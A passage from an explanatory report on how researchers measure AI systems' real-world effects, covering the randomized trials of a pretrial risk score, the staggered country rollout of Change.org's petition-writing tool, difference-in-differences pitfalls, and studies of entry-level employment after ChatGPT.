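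Imai and colleagues deal with this by sorting defendants according to both of their potential outcomes. "Safe" defendants would stay out of trouble whatever the judge did. "Preventable" ones would be arrested again only if released, and "risky" ones would be arrested again either way, for instance because they would soon pay their bail. Here is an invented example, with 100 defendants in each group of a trial:

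| Type | New arrest if released? | New arrest if detained? | Number in each group | Detained without the score | Detained with the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | 70 | 14 | 7 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Risky | Yes | Yes | 10 | 6 | 7 |

In this example, the score helps the judge detain half as many safe people and stop four more crimes, but the total number detained falls only from 28 to 26.

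A researcher can't see anyone's type but can still infer much of this. Everyone who was released and not arrested again must be safe. There are 56 such people in the group without the score and 63 in the group with it. Random assignment puts about the same number of safe people in each group, so seven more safe releases must mean seven fewer needless detentions. New arrests fall from 22 to 18. Safe people are never arrested again and risky people always are, so this drop must come from detaining four more preventable defendants. The records therefore show how much the number of needless detentions changed, but not how many there were or who was needlessly detained.

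The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which is plausible if defendants don't know whether the judge had the score. The second is that detention never causes a crime. Imai and colleagues concede that this could be false if the strain of raising bail money leads someone to commit one.

In the Dane County data, 52.4% of defendants got a signature bond and were not arrested again when judges did not have the score, compared with 53.1% when they did. Allowing for chance, the score could have led to anything from about five fewer needless bail decisions per 100 cases to about four more.

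Imai and colleagues estimated that about 67% of defendants would have attended court with only a signature bond, 13% would have attended only if the judge set cash bail, and 20% would have missed a date regardless. To make these estimates, they had to assume that their data included everything relevant the judge knew. That is doubtful, because the judge sometimes heard about a defendant's job or family and the researchers did not. The score seemed to make the judge more lenient towards women of every type, which suggests that it did not help the judge tell dangerous women from harmless ones. Among men, it may have led to harsher decisions for those who would go on to commit violence. Imai and colleagues call these patterns suggestive, and the effects are small.

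All three outcomes in these analyses are things that defendants might do to the public or the court. None of them measures harm to defendants, such as losing a job or a home while in jail, so even a much larger trial with the same outcomes would miss that harm.

### What if the court simply followed the score?

Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge alone, the judge with the score, and a hypothetical court that always followed the PSA recommendation. They counted two kinds of error: requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, and giving a signature bond to someone who then missed court or was arrested. Giving the judge the score made no significant difference to either.

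No group in the trial had its bail set by the score alone, but the existing records still reveal a lot about what would have happened. In 195 of the 943 cases without the printout, the judge accepted a signature bond although the recommendation was cash bail, and the records show how those people behaved. In another 89 cases, the judge set cash bail although the recommendation was a signature bond, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved without cash bail. The assumption most favourable to the score is that all 89 would have stayed out of trouble. Even then, following the score would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did, provided that at least 90 of the 195 behaved well.

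Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated these best and worst cases with statistical adjustments, and found that always following the score would have led to substantially more needless bail, especially for non-white defendants. The number of people wrongly released generally did not differ significantly. The score alone was therefore harsher than the judge, with no clear gain in safety. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when the researchers prompted it to decide the same cases from the PSA inputs, but this is poor evidence about today's much stronger models.

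Which system is better overall depends on how bad each kind of error is. For violent crime, the judge alone was better if one needless bail decision is at least 0.35 times as bad as wrongly releasing one person who then commits a violent crime. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. Below those values, the data were not enough to tell which system was better.

### One judge in both groups

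The trial randomly selected which cases came with a risk score, but the same judge decided all of them. Raji and Liu (2025) object in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that a judge who sees scores in half the cases may behave differently from one who sees them in every case or in none.

For example, a judge might notice that young defendants with a past missed hearing usually get high scores, and start setting bail for such people even without a printout. This interference between cases would shrink the difference between the groups. Or a judge who wants to treat everyone consistently might ignore the printout because it is missing half the time. The trial would then find no effect, although the same judge might rely on the score once it arrived with every file.

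Raji and Liu mainly model the second possibility. Suppose that following every recommendation would raise the detention rate by 10 percentage points, and that the judge follows a recommendation they disagree with in a share of cases equal to

0.2 + 0.4 × (share of cases that come with a score).

When the judge sees scores in half the cases, he or she defers to the score 40% of the time, so the trial finds an effect of 4 points. If every case had a score, the judge would defer 60% of the time and the effect would be 6 points. The trial therefore underestimates the effect of a full release by a third, even with perfect randomization and unlimited data.

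The trial can also overestimate the effect of a full release. A judge with limited time may stop responding after too many high-risk warnings, in which case doubling the number of scores would make each one less influential.

Imai and colleagues had tested for interference by checking whether the judge's decisions depended on how many defendants had scores on the previous court date. They found no sign of it (p = 0.71), but cautioned that the test could reliably detect only a large influence, one that multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7. Raji and Liu point out that the test would also miss a settled habit. The judge saw scores in about half the cases throughout the trial, so a habit formed in the first few months would affect later decisions equally, regardless of how many defendants had scores on the previous court date.

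Raji and Liu used the Dane County data to simulate courts with two or three judges and see how large the bias could be. One comparison was between a court where two judges each saw scores in half their cases and a court where one judge saw them in every case and the other in none. Changing how the scores were distributed among the judges altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men.

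The simulations show that the bias could be large for some groups if judges respond to scores in the way Raji and Liu programmed the simulated judges to respond. It is unknown whether the Dane County judge did. The results are changes from the trial's original estimate, so a tenfold change does not mean that the true effect is ten times as large. The simulations also treat the real judge's decisions as what the judge would have done without a score, even in cases where the judge had one. Raji and Liu say that the exercise illustrates their model and does not support statistical conclusions.

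The obvious remedy is to randomize judges, so that some always get the score and others never do. That was impossible in a trial with one judge. Even with ten judges in each group, researchers could easily mistake differences in the judges' harshness for an effect of the score.

### Utah, where the judges were the harsh ones

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a larger trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first-arrest cases. The researchers randomized by defendant, so anyone arrested again stayed in the same group. The judges decided from files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same material, including the police officers' written accounts. This makes it more plausible than in Dane County that the researchers knew everything relevant that the judges knew.

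This time the score changed the average decision. Judges released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they had no score and 23.6% when they had one, a difference of 5.3 percentage points (95% interval roughly 3.7 to 6.9). The published rates imply that about 16.3% of defendants were arrested again within two years when judges had no score and about 17.1% when they had one. Chance could easily explain that difference, and the data are compatible with a small fall in arrests or a rise of up to about 2.3 percentage points.

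The PSA recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions in Dane County but much milder than the judges' decisions in Utah. In Utah, the recommendation was release in about two-thirds of cases, while judges without the score released fewer than one defendant in five. Both the judges and the local formula that turns scores into recommendations differ from place to place. A court therefore cannot tell from another court's trial whether the PSA will put more or fewer people in jail, unless it also knows how its own judges decide without the score.

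Utah's judges handled cases both with and without the score, so Raji and Liu's objection applies here too. If seeing so many recommendations for release also made the judges more lenient in cases without the score, the true effect of introducing it was larger than 5.3 points.

*Triage Score* drops the assumption that detention never causes crime. It adds a "backlash" type, a defendant who would be arrested again only if the judge imposed cash bail. It also separates bail that prevents a crime from bail that makes no difference because the defendant would have offended anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues had counted both as correct decisions.

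Whether the score improved the judges' decisions depends on how much weight one gives to the harms of cash bail, new crimes and needless detention. Judges imposed cash bail less often when they had the score, so the more harmful one thinks cash bail is, the better their decisions with the score look. Under some weightings the judges did better with the score, and under others it was unclear from the data whether they did better with or without it.

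## A writing tool released country by country: Change.org

The trials described so far required someone to randomly assign an AI system or a break from one. When a company releases a product in some countries before others, researchers can sometimes find a comparison group without the company's help. Change.org, a website where anyone can start a petition, released a petition-drafting tool this way in 2023. The user typed a short description of a cause, and a language model from OpenAI wrote the rest. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used the delay between countries to estimate how the tool affected petitions and the support they attracted.

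### Eleven weeks without the tool in Australia

Change.org gave the tool to all users in the United States, Britain and Canada at the start of October 2023, and to Australians in late December. Two employees told the researchers that internal logistics caused the delay. This is reassuring because logistics have no obvious connection to how well Australian petitions were doing.

The researchers had no access to Change.org's internal data, so they collected petitions from the public site. Their main difference-in-differences comparison uses 279,131 English-language petitions from the four countries. Of these, 237,020 date from the 65 weeks before April 2023 and 42,111 from the eleven weeks when only Australians lacked the tool.

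The treatment was access to the tool, so the results are intention-to-treat effects. Many people used the tool. In the last of the eleven weeks, the researchers' detector for AI-written petitions flagged 67.9% of petitions in the three countries with the tool and 27.7% in Australia.

| Outcome | Before the tool | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +53.6 words | 47.1 to 60.2 |
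| Median reading level (US school grade) | 8 | +1.5 grades | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Average similarity between petitions | 0.240 | +0.056 | 0.049 to 0.063 |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | 35% | −2.5 points | −6.4 to +1.3 |

Petitions became harder to read and about 49% longer. They also became more alike, with average similarity rising by 23%. To measure this, the researchers converted each petition into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its content, then scored the similarity of every pair of petitions from the same country and week on a scale from −1 to 1.

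This increase in similarity could be a harm even if the tool makes every petition better written. Corpus and colleagues worry that uniform language makes it harder to recognize an authentic petition. In a sample of 417 petitions, before the tool arrived, those that human raters found more persuasive were more likely to receive a comment, but this relationship was weaker afterwards. Perhaps readers used to take a well-argued petition as a sign that somebody cared enough to write it.

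### What the interval allows and excludes

When the researchers registered their plan, they chose as their main outcome the share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days. Only people who have signed a petition can comment on it, so a comment is a sign of fairly strong support.

If 35% of petitions would have received a comment without the tool, the interval is compatible with 28.6% to 36.3% receiving one with it. This is good evidence against a large benefit but much weaker evidence against harm, because at the lower end nearly a fifth of the petitions that would have received a comment would get none.

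These figures describe the effect of access to the tool. In the final week, access was associated with an increase of about 40 percentage points in the share of AI-written petitions. If the tool affected only the petitions it helped to write, the effect on each of those would be roughly two and a half times as large, or about −6 points, with an interval from −16 to +3. But this estimate would be wrong if the tool also affected other petitions. For example, readers who see many AI-written petitions may start to ignore those written by people.

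The lack of improvement is surprising because the petitions looked better. Fourteen graduate students rated the sample of 417 petitions on a five-point scale. Average writing quality rose from 2.7 before the tool to 3.4 afterwards, and persuasiveness rose from 2.5 to 3.1. These simple before-and-after comparisons may partly reflect the spread of ChatGPT, but they give no sign that the tool wrote bad petitions.

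Corpus and colleagues suggest that the drafts may have been polished but lacking in local knowledge, that readers may have suspected AI had written them, or that writers may have felt less attached to a petition they hadn't written and shared it less with friends. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The tool may instead have changed who published petitions. If it encouraged less committed people to publish, the share of petitions with a comment would fall even if the tool didn't make anyone's petition do worse. The researchers detected no change in the number of people writing petitions, but they could not see abandoned drafts, so they could not tell whether the tool helped less committed writers finish.

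They also examined 4,611 people in the three countries who wrote more than one petition. Among those who gained the tool between petitions, the odds of receiving a comment were 25% lower for the second petition than for the first. The odds also fell by 17% among people who wrote both petitions before the tool existed, and the difference between the two falls is well within what chance could produce. The odds fell most, by 34%, among people who had the tool for both petitions, and gaining access cannot explain that fall.

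### How much can one control country show?

The data include 20,243 Australian petitions over the 102-week study period, or about 200 a week, which makes roughly 2,200 in the eleven weeks that matter most. In a sample of that size, chance could easily move the share of petitions with a comment by two percentage points. Having ten times as many American petitions does not reduce this uncertainty.

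Collecting more Australian petitions would not correct for events that affect the whole country. For example, Australians voted in a national referendum on 14 October 2023. If the campaign made them more eager to comment on petitions, the other three countries would look worse by comparison, and researchers would wrongly attribute the difference to the tool.

The right width for the intervals depends on which observations are treated as independent. Researchers group observations that may share the same shocks into *clusters* and allow for any similarity within each one. Corpus and colleagues clustered by month, which gave them 18 clusters. This accounts for an event that affects all four countries in October, but it treats October and November as separate evidence, which would be wrong if something unusual happened in Australia through both months.

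Clustering by country accounts for long-lasting national events, but it leaves only four clusters, which the researchers consider too few for a reliable calculation. The interval for comments then widens to between −8.3 and +3.3 points. The share of petitions that reached ten signatures fell by an estimated 5.3 points, which is highly significant with clustering by month (p = 0.001) but not significant with clustering by country, where the interval runs from −11.6 to +0.95. The increase in length is clear with either method, and the interval is 39 to 68 words with clustering by country. A single control country was enough to establish a very large change in the text, but not a modest change in public support.

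The researchers also had to drop half a year of data. From April to September 2023, Change.org tested versions of the tool on some users in the three countries, and outsiders could not tell which users. Counting those months as "before" would have included part of the tool's effect in the baseline. Without them, the comparison jumps from the end of March to the start of October, so anything else in between that affected Australia differently from the other countries is counted as an effect of the tool.

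To test whether such a gap produces false effects, Corpus and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the tool had arrived in October 2022, a year early, and again skipped the preceding six months. They found no significant effects on text or support. This *placebo test* is some evidence against false effects from causes such as seasonal changes, but it cannot rule out effects from other events that happened only in the following year.

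The researchers checked for parallel trends by fitting a straight line to each outcome over the 65 weeks before testing began. The slopes for Australia and the other countries did not differ significantly, but this check can miss a moderate divergence because the weekly data are noisy and come from one small country. New Zealand and India also received the tool late. Their earlier trends were too different for them to serve as main controls, so the researchers instead included them in a *synthetic control*, a mixture of late countries weighted to match the earlier trend of a country that got the tool sooner. This gave effects of similar size in the same direction.

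Writers in all four countries could also paste in text from ChatGPT. The detector flagged 8.8% of petitions in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so many of those were probably false alarms. By December 2023 it flagged over a quarter of Australian petitions, which suggests that many Australians were using other AI tools. The counterfactual is therefore a petition site without a built-in writing tool, whose users can still get AI help elsewhere. That is the right comparison for a company deciding whether to add such a tool, but it probably understates the effect of AI writing as a whole on petitions.

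The researchers departed from their registered plan in a few ways. They used a stricter test of whether a petition was in English, excluded very short petitions, left a planned weighting method out of the main analysis, and later added the study of similarity. Restoring the short petitions made little difference. When the researchers used the weighting and adjusted for several traits of petitions and their writers, support showed no clear change in either direction, which is another reason not to treat the estimated fall as established.

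### When an earlier release spoils the comparison

All three treated countries in the Change.org study got the full tool on the same date, and the analysis stopped before Australia got it, so Australia was an untreated control throughout. This is an advantage over many staggered rollouts, where groups get a system on several different dates and the usual method of analysis can give badly wrong results.

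That method is a regression with *two-way fixed effects*:

outcome = constant for the unit + constant for the period + β × (1 if the unit has the system, 0 if not) + noise.

The unit constants allow for lasting differences between places, and the period constants allow for changes that affect every place equally. β is meant to capture the effect of the system. With two groups and two periods, β equals the ordinary difference-in-differences estimate.

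Now suppose that an AI system reaches one region in period 2 and another in period 3. There is no underlying trend, so both regions would have stayed at zero without it, and every number above zero is harm that the system caused:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early region | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Late region | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The system harmed each region in every period the region had it, by an average of (2 + 6 + 2) ÷ 3 = 3.3, but the regression estimate of β is exactly 0.

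To see why, it helps to split the estimate into simpler comparisons. With this pattern of dates, β is the average of two difference-in-differences calculations:

early against late, periods 1 to 2: (2 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 2
late against early, periods 2 to 3: (2 − 0) − (6 − 2) = −2

The first calculation is fine, because the late region doesn't have the system yet. The second uses the early region as the control while harm there is still growing, so it treats that region's rise of 4 as the rise the late region would have had anyway. Harm in the late region rose by only 2, so the system appears to have prevented harm there. Averaging the two results gives an effect of zero.

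Parallel trends holds in this example, so no check of earlier trends would reveal the problem. The regression is wrong because the effect grows over time. If harm in the early region had stayed at 2, the second calculation would have been (2 − 0) − (2 − 2) = 2, and the regression would have given the right answer. This is a serious concern for studies of AI, because harms such as dependency or the loss of a skill could well grow with use.

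Scott Cunningham's textbook chapter *Complex Diff-in-Diff Designs* gives a more extreme example. In a simulation of 1,000 firms, four groups receive a tax credit in different years, and its benefit grows every year. The true average effect is 82, but the regression estimate is −6.69. Half of the regression's weight is on comparisons that use firms already receiving the credit as controls, and the average estimate from those comparisons is −65.18.

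The error is often smaller. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) simulated 5,000 software teams that adopted AI at different dates, and found that the regression underestimated the effects by 8 to 16%. But a researcher with real data doesn't know the true effect, and so can't calculate the error.

The economists Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published a remedy in 2021. Their method estimates a separate effect for each group in each period, and uses only groups that don't yet have the system as controls:

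effect on a group in period t = (its change from just before its release to t) − (the change over the same time in groups still without the system).

The researcher then averages these effects. In the example, the method gives an effect of 2 for the early region in period 2. It gives no estimate for period 3, because by then no region is left without the system. Having no estimate for that period is frustrating, but it is better than having an estimate of zero.

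Suppose a third region never gets the system and stays at 0. The effects in period 3 are then (6 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 6 for the early region and (2 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 2 for the late one. Together with the 2 from period 2, they average 3.3, which is correct. The ordinary regression on the same three regions gives 2, so adding a clean control group reduces the regression's error but doesn't remove it.

The remedy still requires parallel trends. It also assumes that people do not change their behaviour because they expect the release, and that a group keeps the system after receiving it.

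### When people choose their own start date

Employees often decide for themselves when to start using AI at work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code). The researchers had records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and based their estimates on 564 of them. Of these, 451 adopted one of the company's two main AI tools at some point and 113 never did.

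Early adopters had already been producing far more than their colleagues, by nearly two standard deviations, before they touched the tools. He and colleagues therefore compared changes in each developer's output around the date of adoption, and the answer depended heavily on the method:

| Method | Estimated rise in monthly pull requests |
|---|---|
| Regression with one shift after the announcement | 42% |
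| Regression with a separate constant for each month | 22% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna's method | 18% (not significant) |
| A similar method by Borusyak and colleagues | 14% (p < 0.10) |

Controlling for each month separately cuts the estimate by almost half, because output was rising across the company and the simpler regression included some of that rise in the estimated effect of adoption. The methods in the last two rows compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted.

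These two methods gave lower estimates than the ordinary regression, which is surprising because the gain from AI seemed to grow with use, and the example above shows that growing effects pull the ordinary regression's estimate down. He and colleagues think the lower estimates are too low. In early 2026, output rose steeply among developers with and without the tools, and these methods treat the shared rise as a time trend unrelated to AI. That would be a mistake if AI also caused the rise among non-users, perhaps by speeding up the review of everyone's code. If something else caused the rise, the lower estimates are better.

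The control group also included 36 developers, out of 113 who supposedly never adopted AI, who had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-made. This would tend to make the estimated effect too small. Interference between developers could have made it too large. The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, so developers without AI may have had less time to write code because they had more of their AI-using colleagues' code to review.

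Because developers chose when to start using AI, none of these methods can rule out that something else changed their output in the same month. Output was flat in the months before adoption, which is evidence that developers did not start using AI because they were already speeding up. But a developer might move to a new project, with more code to write and less old code to work around, and try an AI tool for the first time that week. Output would then jump even if the tool did nothing. The estimated gain was 44% in newer collections of code and 12%, which was not significant, in older ones. AI may work better on new code, but the same pattern would appear if people tended to take up AI when they started something new.

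He and colleagues checked whether developers were splitting their work into smaller pieces or working longer hours. The pull requests got larger, and extra working days accounted for at most about a fifth of the gain. These checks make some explanations less likely, but they don't show why a particular person started in March instead of May.

The same problem can make a harmless product look harmful. If people turn to a chatbot for medical advice in the week their symptoms begin, their health will worsen just after they start using it, and the months before will look normal. At Change.org, by contrast, writers chose whether to use the tool but not when it became available in their country, so their choices did not determine which group they were in.

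### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

The best precedent for measuring a mental-health harm in this way comes from social media. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and gradually admitted other colleges until September 2006, when it opened to the general public. Students needed an email address from an admitted college to join. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined the dates Facebook reached 775 colleges with 17 waves of a national survey of student health.

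They found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. They calculated that this is equivalent to depression rising from 25% to 27% of students, and to about 22% of the effect of losing a job. Students were also more likely to report that poor mental health had hurt their academic work.

Braghieri and colleagues show that more selective colleges generally got Facebook earlier. Mental health might already have been worsening faster at those colleges, so the researchers allowed colleges that joined at different stages to follow different straight-line trends. They also compared students at the same college in the same survey wave who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time, which does not require parallel trends across colleges.

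The estimated harm grew with exposure, at least over the first two and a half years. Two-way fixed effects can fail in this situation, but the finding held when the researchers checked it with several of the newer methods.

Because Facebook became available to everyone at a college at once, the estimate includes effects on students who never joined and on those who joined because their friends had. Deactivation experiments on individuals, like the one with ChatGPT users, miss these effects. Students answering a routine health survey also had less reason than paid volunteers to guess what the researchers hoped to find, although their answers were still self-reported.

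The harm was greatest among students whose age, sex and other fixed traits suggested a high risk of mental illness. Diagnoses of depression and the use of antidepressants also rose in that group, so the evidence there does not come only from how students described their feelings. The results also fit the idea that Facebook encouraged students to compare themselves unfavourably with others. For instance, the effects were particularly strong among students living off campus, who would have seen evidence of parties they had missed.

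Facebook's staggered release to colleges shows that researchers can detect a small average change in mental health under conditions that AI companies could reproduce. A national survey already included the relevant questions before the release, hundreds of colleges joined at different times, and the email requirement kept out students at other colleges. Facebook also had few close substitutes, whereas Australians without Change.org's tool could use ChatGPT. The findings don't establish how today's Facebook affects adults, or how a chatbot affects anyone.

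Even this design works only while some people don't yet have the product. Facebook had no comparison colleges left once it opened to everyone, and Australia stopped being a control for Change.org after eleven weeks. A harm that takes five years to develop would not appear in either comparison.

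## Entry-level jobs after ChatGPT was released to everyone at once

The Change.org study was possible because Australians got a writing tool eleven weeks after Americans did. OpenAI, by contrast, released ChatGPT to most of the world on the same day, 30 November 2022. A few countries, including China, Russia and North Korea, blocked it, but their labour markets are a poor guide to how American employment would have developed without it.

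Economists therefore compare occupations instead of countries. A chatbot can do much of a copywriter's work and very little of a roofer's, so if chatbots destroy jobs, employment of copywriters should fall relative to that of roofers after November 2022. Most of the dispute concerns people in their early twenties, because firms that need fewer staff may stop hiring before they lay anyone off.

### How researchers score an occupation

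Economists usually start with O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. For *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, had human raters and the language model GPT-4 judge each task. A task counts as 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, at the same quality. It counts as 0.5 if that would require extra software built around the model, and as 0 otherwise. An occupation's *exposure score* is the average across its tasks. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, four counting as 1 and two as 0.5, its score is (4 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.5. Economists then rank occupations by score and divide them into fifths.

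An occupation gets the same score whether or not anyone in it uses AI. The Anthropic Economic Index comes closer to measuring actual use. It sorts conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, by the work task they resemble and by whether the user hands the task to Claude or works on it with Claude. But the index covers only one company's users, and it began in 2025, when employers might already have changed how they assign work.

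With scores in hand, researchers calculate a difference-in-differences in which groups of occupations take the place of regions:

estimated effect = employment growth in more exposed occupations − employment growth in less exposed occupations.

The parallel trends assumption here is that office jobs and manual jobs would have grown at the same rate after 2022 without chatbots. More exposed occupations tend to be better-paid office jobs that require a degree, so anything else that affected those jobs differently from manual jobs will look like an effect of AI.

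### American payrolls through June 2026

The most discussed study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. It covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three-fifths it grew by about 10%. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81).

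Older workers showed no comparable gap, whereas an event that hurt a whole occupation should normally hurt its 40-year-olds too. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%, compared with 6% in the whole sample, so the records show no general loss of jobs.

The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them. Young people in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before, and base pay hardly differed by exposure. Employment also fell most in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. For each standard deviation increase in automation, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower, and this association weakened with age.

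Brynjolfsson and colleagues then compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using data from firms with records going back to 2018 and adjusting for other differences between occupations. The intervals below are calculated from their published standard errors.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
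| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Adjusting for education halves the estimate. If the pandemic disrupted the schooling of people who were about to enter graduate jobs, the smaller figure is closer to the truth. But chatbots may be best at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The data can hardly distinguish these explanations, because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

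The headline figures in the two versions also come from different methods. In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 16% relative decline after comparing exposed and less exposed workers within the same firm, which removes shocks that hit a whole firm at once. The 19% in the 2026 version comes from a simple comparison without that adjustment. By that simple measure, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. But the within-firm estimate for the most exposed fifth shrank after the researchers improved how they assign occupations to workers. With the original rules for selecting firms, it went from a fall of about 11% (p = 0.02) to one of about 5% (p = 0.26). The estimate for the next most exposed fifth held up, at about 12%.

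ADP's clients are not a random sample of employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in ADP's payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with an interval from −5.5 to +1.1. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree most about education, health care and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the disagreement. The evidence for a decline in entry-level work is much stronger for white-collar industries than for the economy as a whole.

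### What else changed around 2022

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. When borrowing is more expensive, firms expand less and hire fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. They concede that their measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper by Tucker, estimates that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment.

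Overhiring could also explain the missing jobs. Employment in the technology industry grew sharply in the early 2020s and has since softened, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*. A tax change in 2022 also made programmers more expensive to employ, because American firms could no longer immediately deduct the cost of developing software. If either explanation were the main one, the gap should largely disappear outside technology. But it hardly changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations, and it shrank only slightly when they left out technology firms.

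The objection that the decline began before ChatGPT's release is harder to dismiss. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes this objection, and the payroll data partly support it. Young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, when the pandemic hit manual and service work hardest. They lost those 13 points by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and about 17 more by June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the decline were only the end of a pandemic boom, it should have stopped at the pre-pandemic level.

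That is good evidence against a temporary boom, but it does not rule out a longer decline with another cause. The exposed group lost roughly 5 points a year between mid-2020 and ChatGPT's release, and roughly the same afterwards. Extending the earlier fall in a straight line would have predicted most of the later one without any knowledge of chatbots. Attributing the later fall to chatbots depends on whether exposed occupations would otherwise have levelled off in late 2022, and nobody observed that.

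Remote work could be such a longer-running cause, since new staff are harder to train from a distance. Using online profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappeared once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis on payroll data and found that AI exposure still mattered but remote work did not. The two teams also defined "junior" differently, the first by role and the second by age.

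Finally, a general hiring slowdown can produce a gap between occupations even if it affects them all equally. Suppose people enter one occupation at 22, after university, and another at 18. Hiring then halves in both for two years. In the graduate occupation, the 22- and 23-year-olds were hired during the slowdown, so there are half as many of them, and employment in the 22–25 age group drops by a quarter. In the other occupation, everyone in that age group was hired before the slowdown, so their employment doesn't change. Older workers look unaffected in both. This pattern resembles the payroll findings, but it arises without any effect from AI.

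*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes a similar argument in the recent literature. Findings by Brynjolfsson and colleagues count against this argument. They found a gap in occupations where few workers have degrees and among 18- to 21-year-olds, although the figures for that age group are more volatile.

### Danish workplaces that took up chatbots

If AI is the cause, early-career jobs should disappear mainly at employers that use it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could check this in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* because Statistics Denmark let them link a survey to official records of earnings and hours. In late 2024, about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces reported whether they used chatbots and whether their employers encouraged it. The workers came from 11 highly exposed occupations, including accounting, software development and teaching.

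Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in earnings and hours since November 2022 and found that chatbots' effects were close to zero. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Even users who reported saving over an hour a day had no detectable gain. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar people who neither used chatbots nor had such encouragement, but they had already earned that much more before ChatGPT existed.

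Denmark, too, had a fall in early-career employment in several exposed occupations, but it was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The confidence interval excludes a drop of more than a third of a percentage point in those workplaces' share of early-career workers. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so adoption could explain at most

0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points

of an overall fall of about 0.6 points, or less than a quarter of it.

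This evidence is more direct than an exposure score, but it has limits. About 40% of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had still tried them at work, which makes the two groups less different. A firm might also stop hiring because it expects AI to do the work later. It would then count as a non-adopter, and its reduced hiring would make adopters look better by comparison. The records also end in December 2024, so they don't cover the effects of more capable models over the following two years.

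Evidence from American firms that adopted AI points the other way. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at these firms, mainly because they hired fewer juniors. The study inferred adoption from job advertisements that ask for AI skills. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such advertisements show who uses a general chatbot, because installing one doesn't require a specialist.

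### Losses that both groups share

Suppose that more and less exposed occupations would each have had 100 jobs without AI:

| | Jobs without AI | Jobs with AI | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 100 | 85 | −15 |
| Less exposed occupations | 100 | 95 | −5 |

The comparison gives −15 − (−5) = −10, although AI destroyed 20 jobs in all. If the less exposed occupations had also lost 15, the estimate would be zero. Difference-in-differences subtracts any change the two groups share, even if AI caused it. Economists call the subtracted part the *missing intercept*. AI could cause a shared loss if, for example, office workers who lost their jobs spent less in restaurants and shops.

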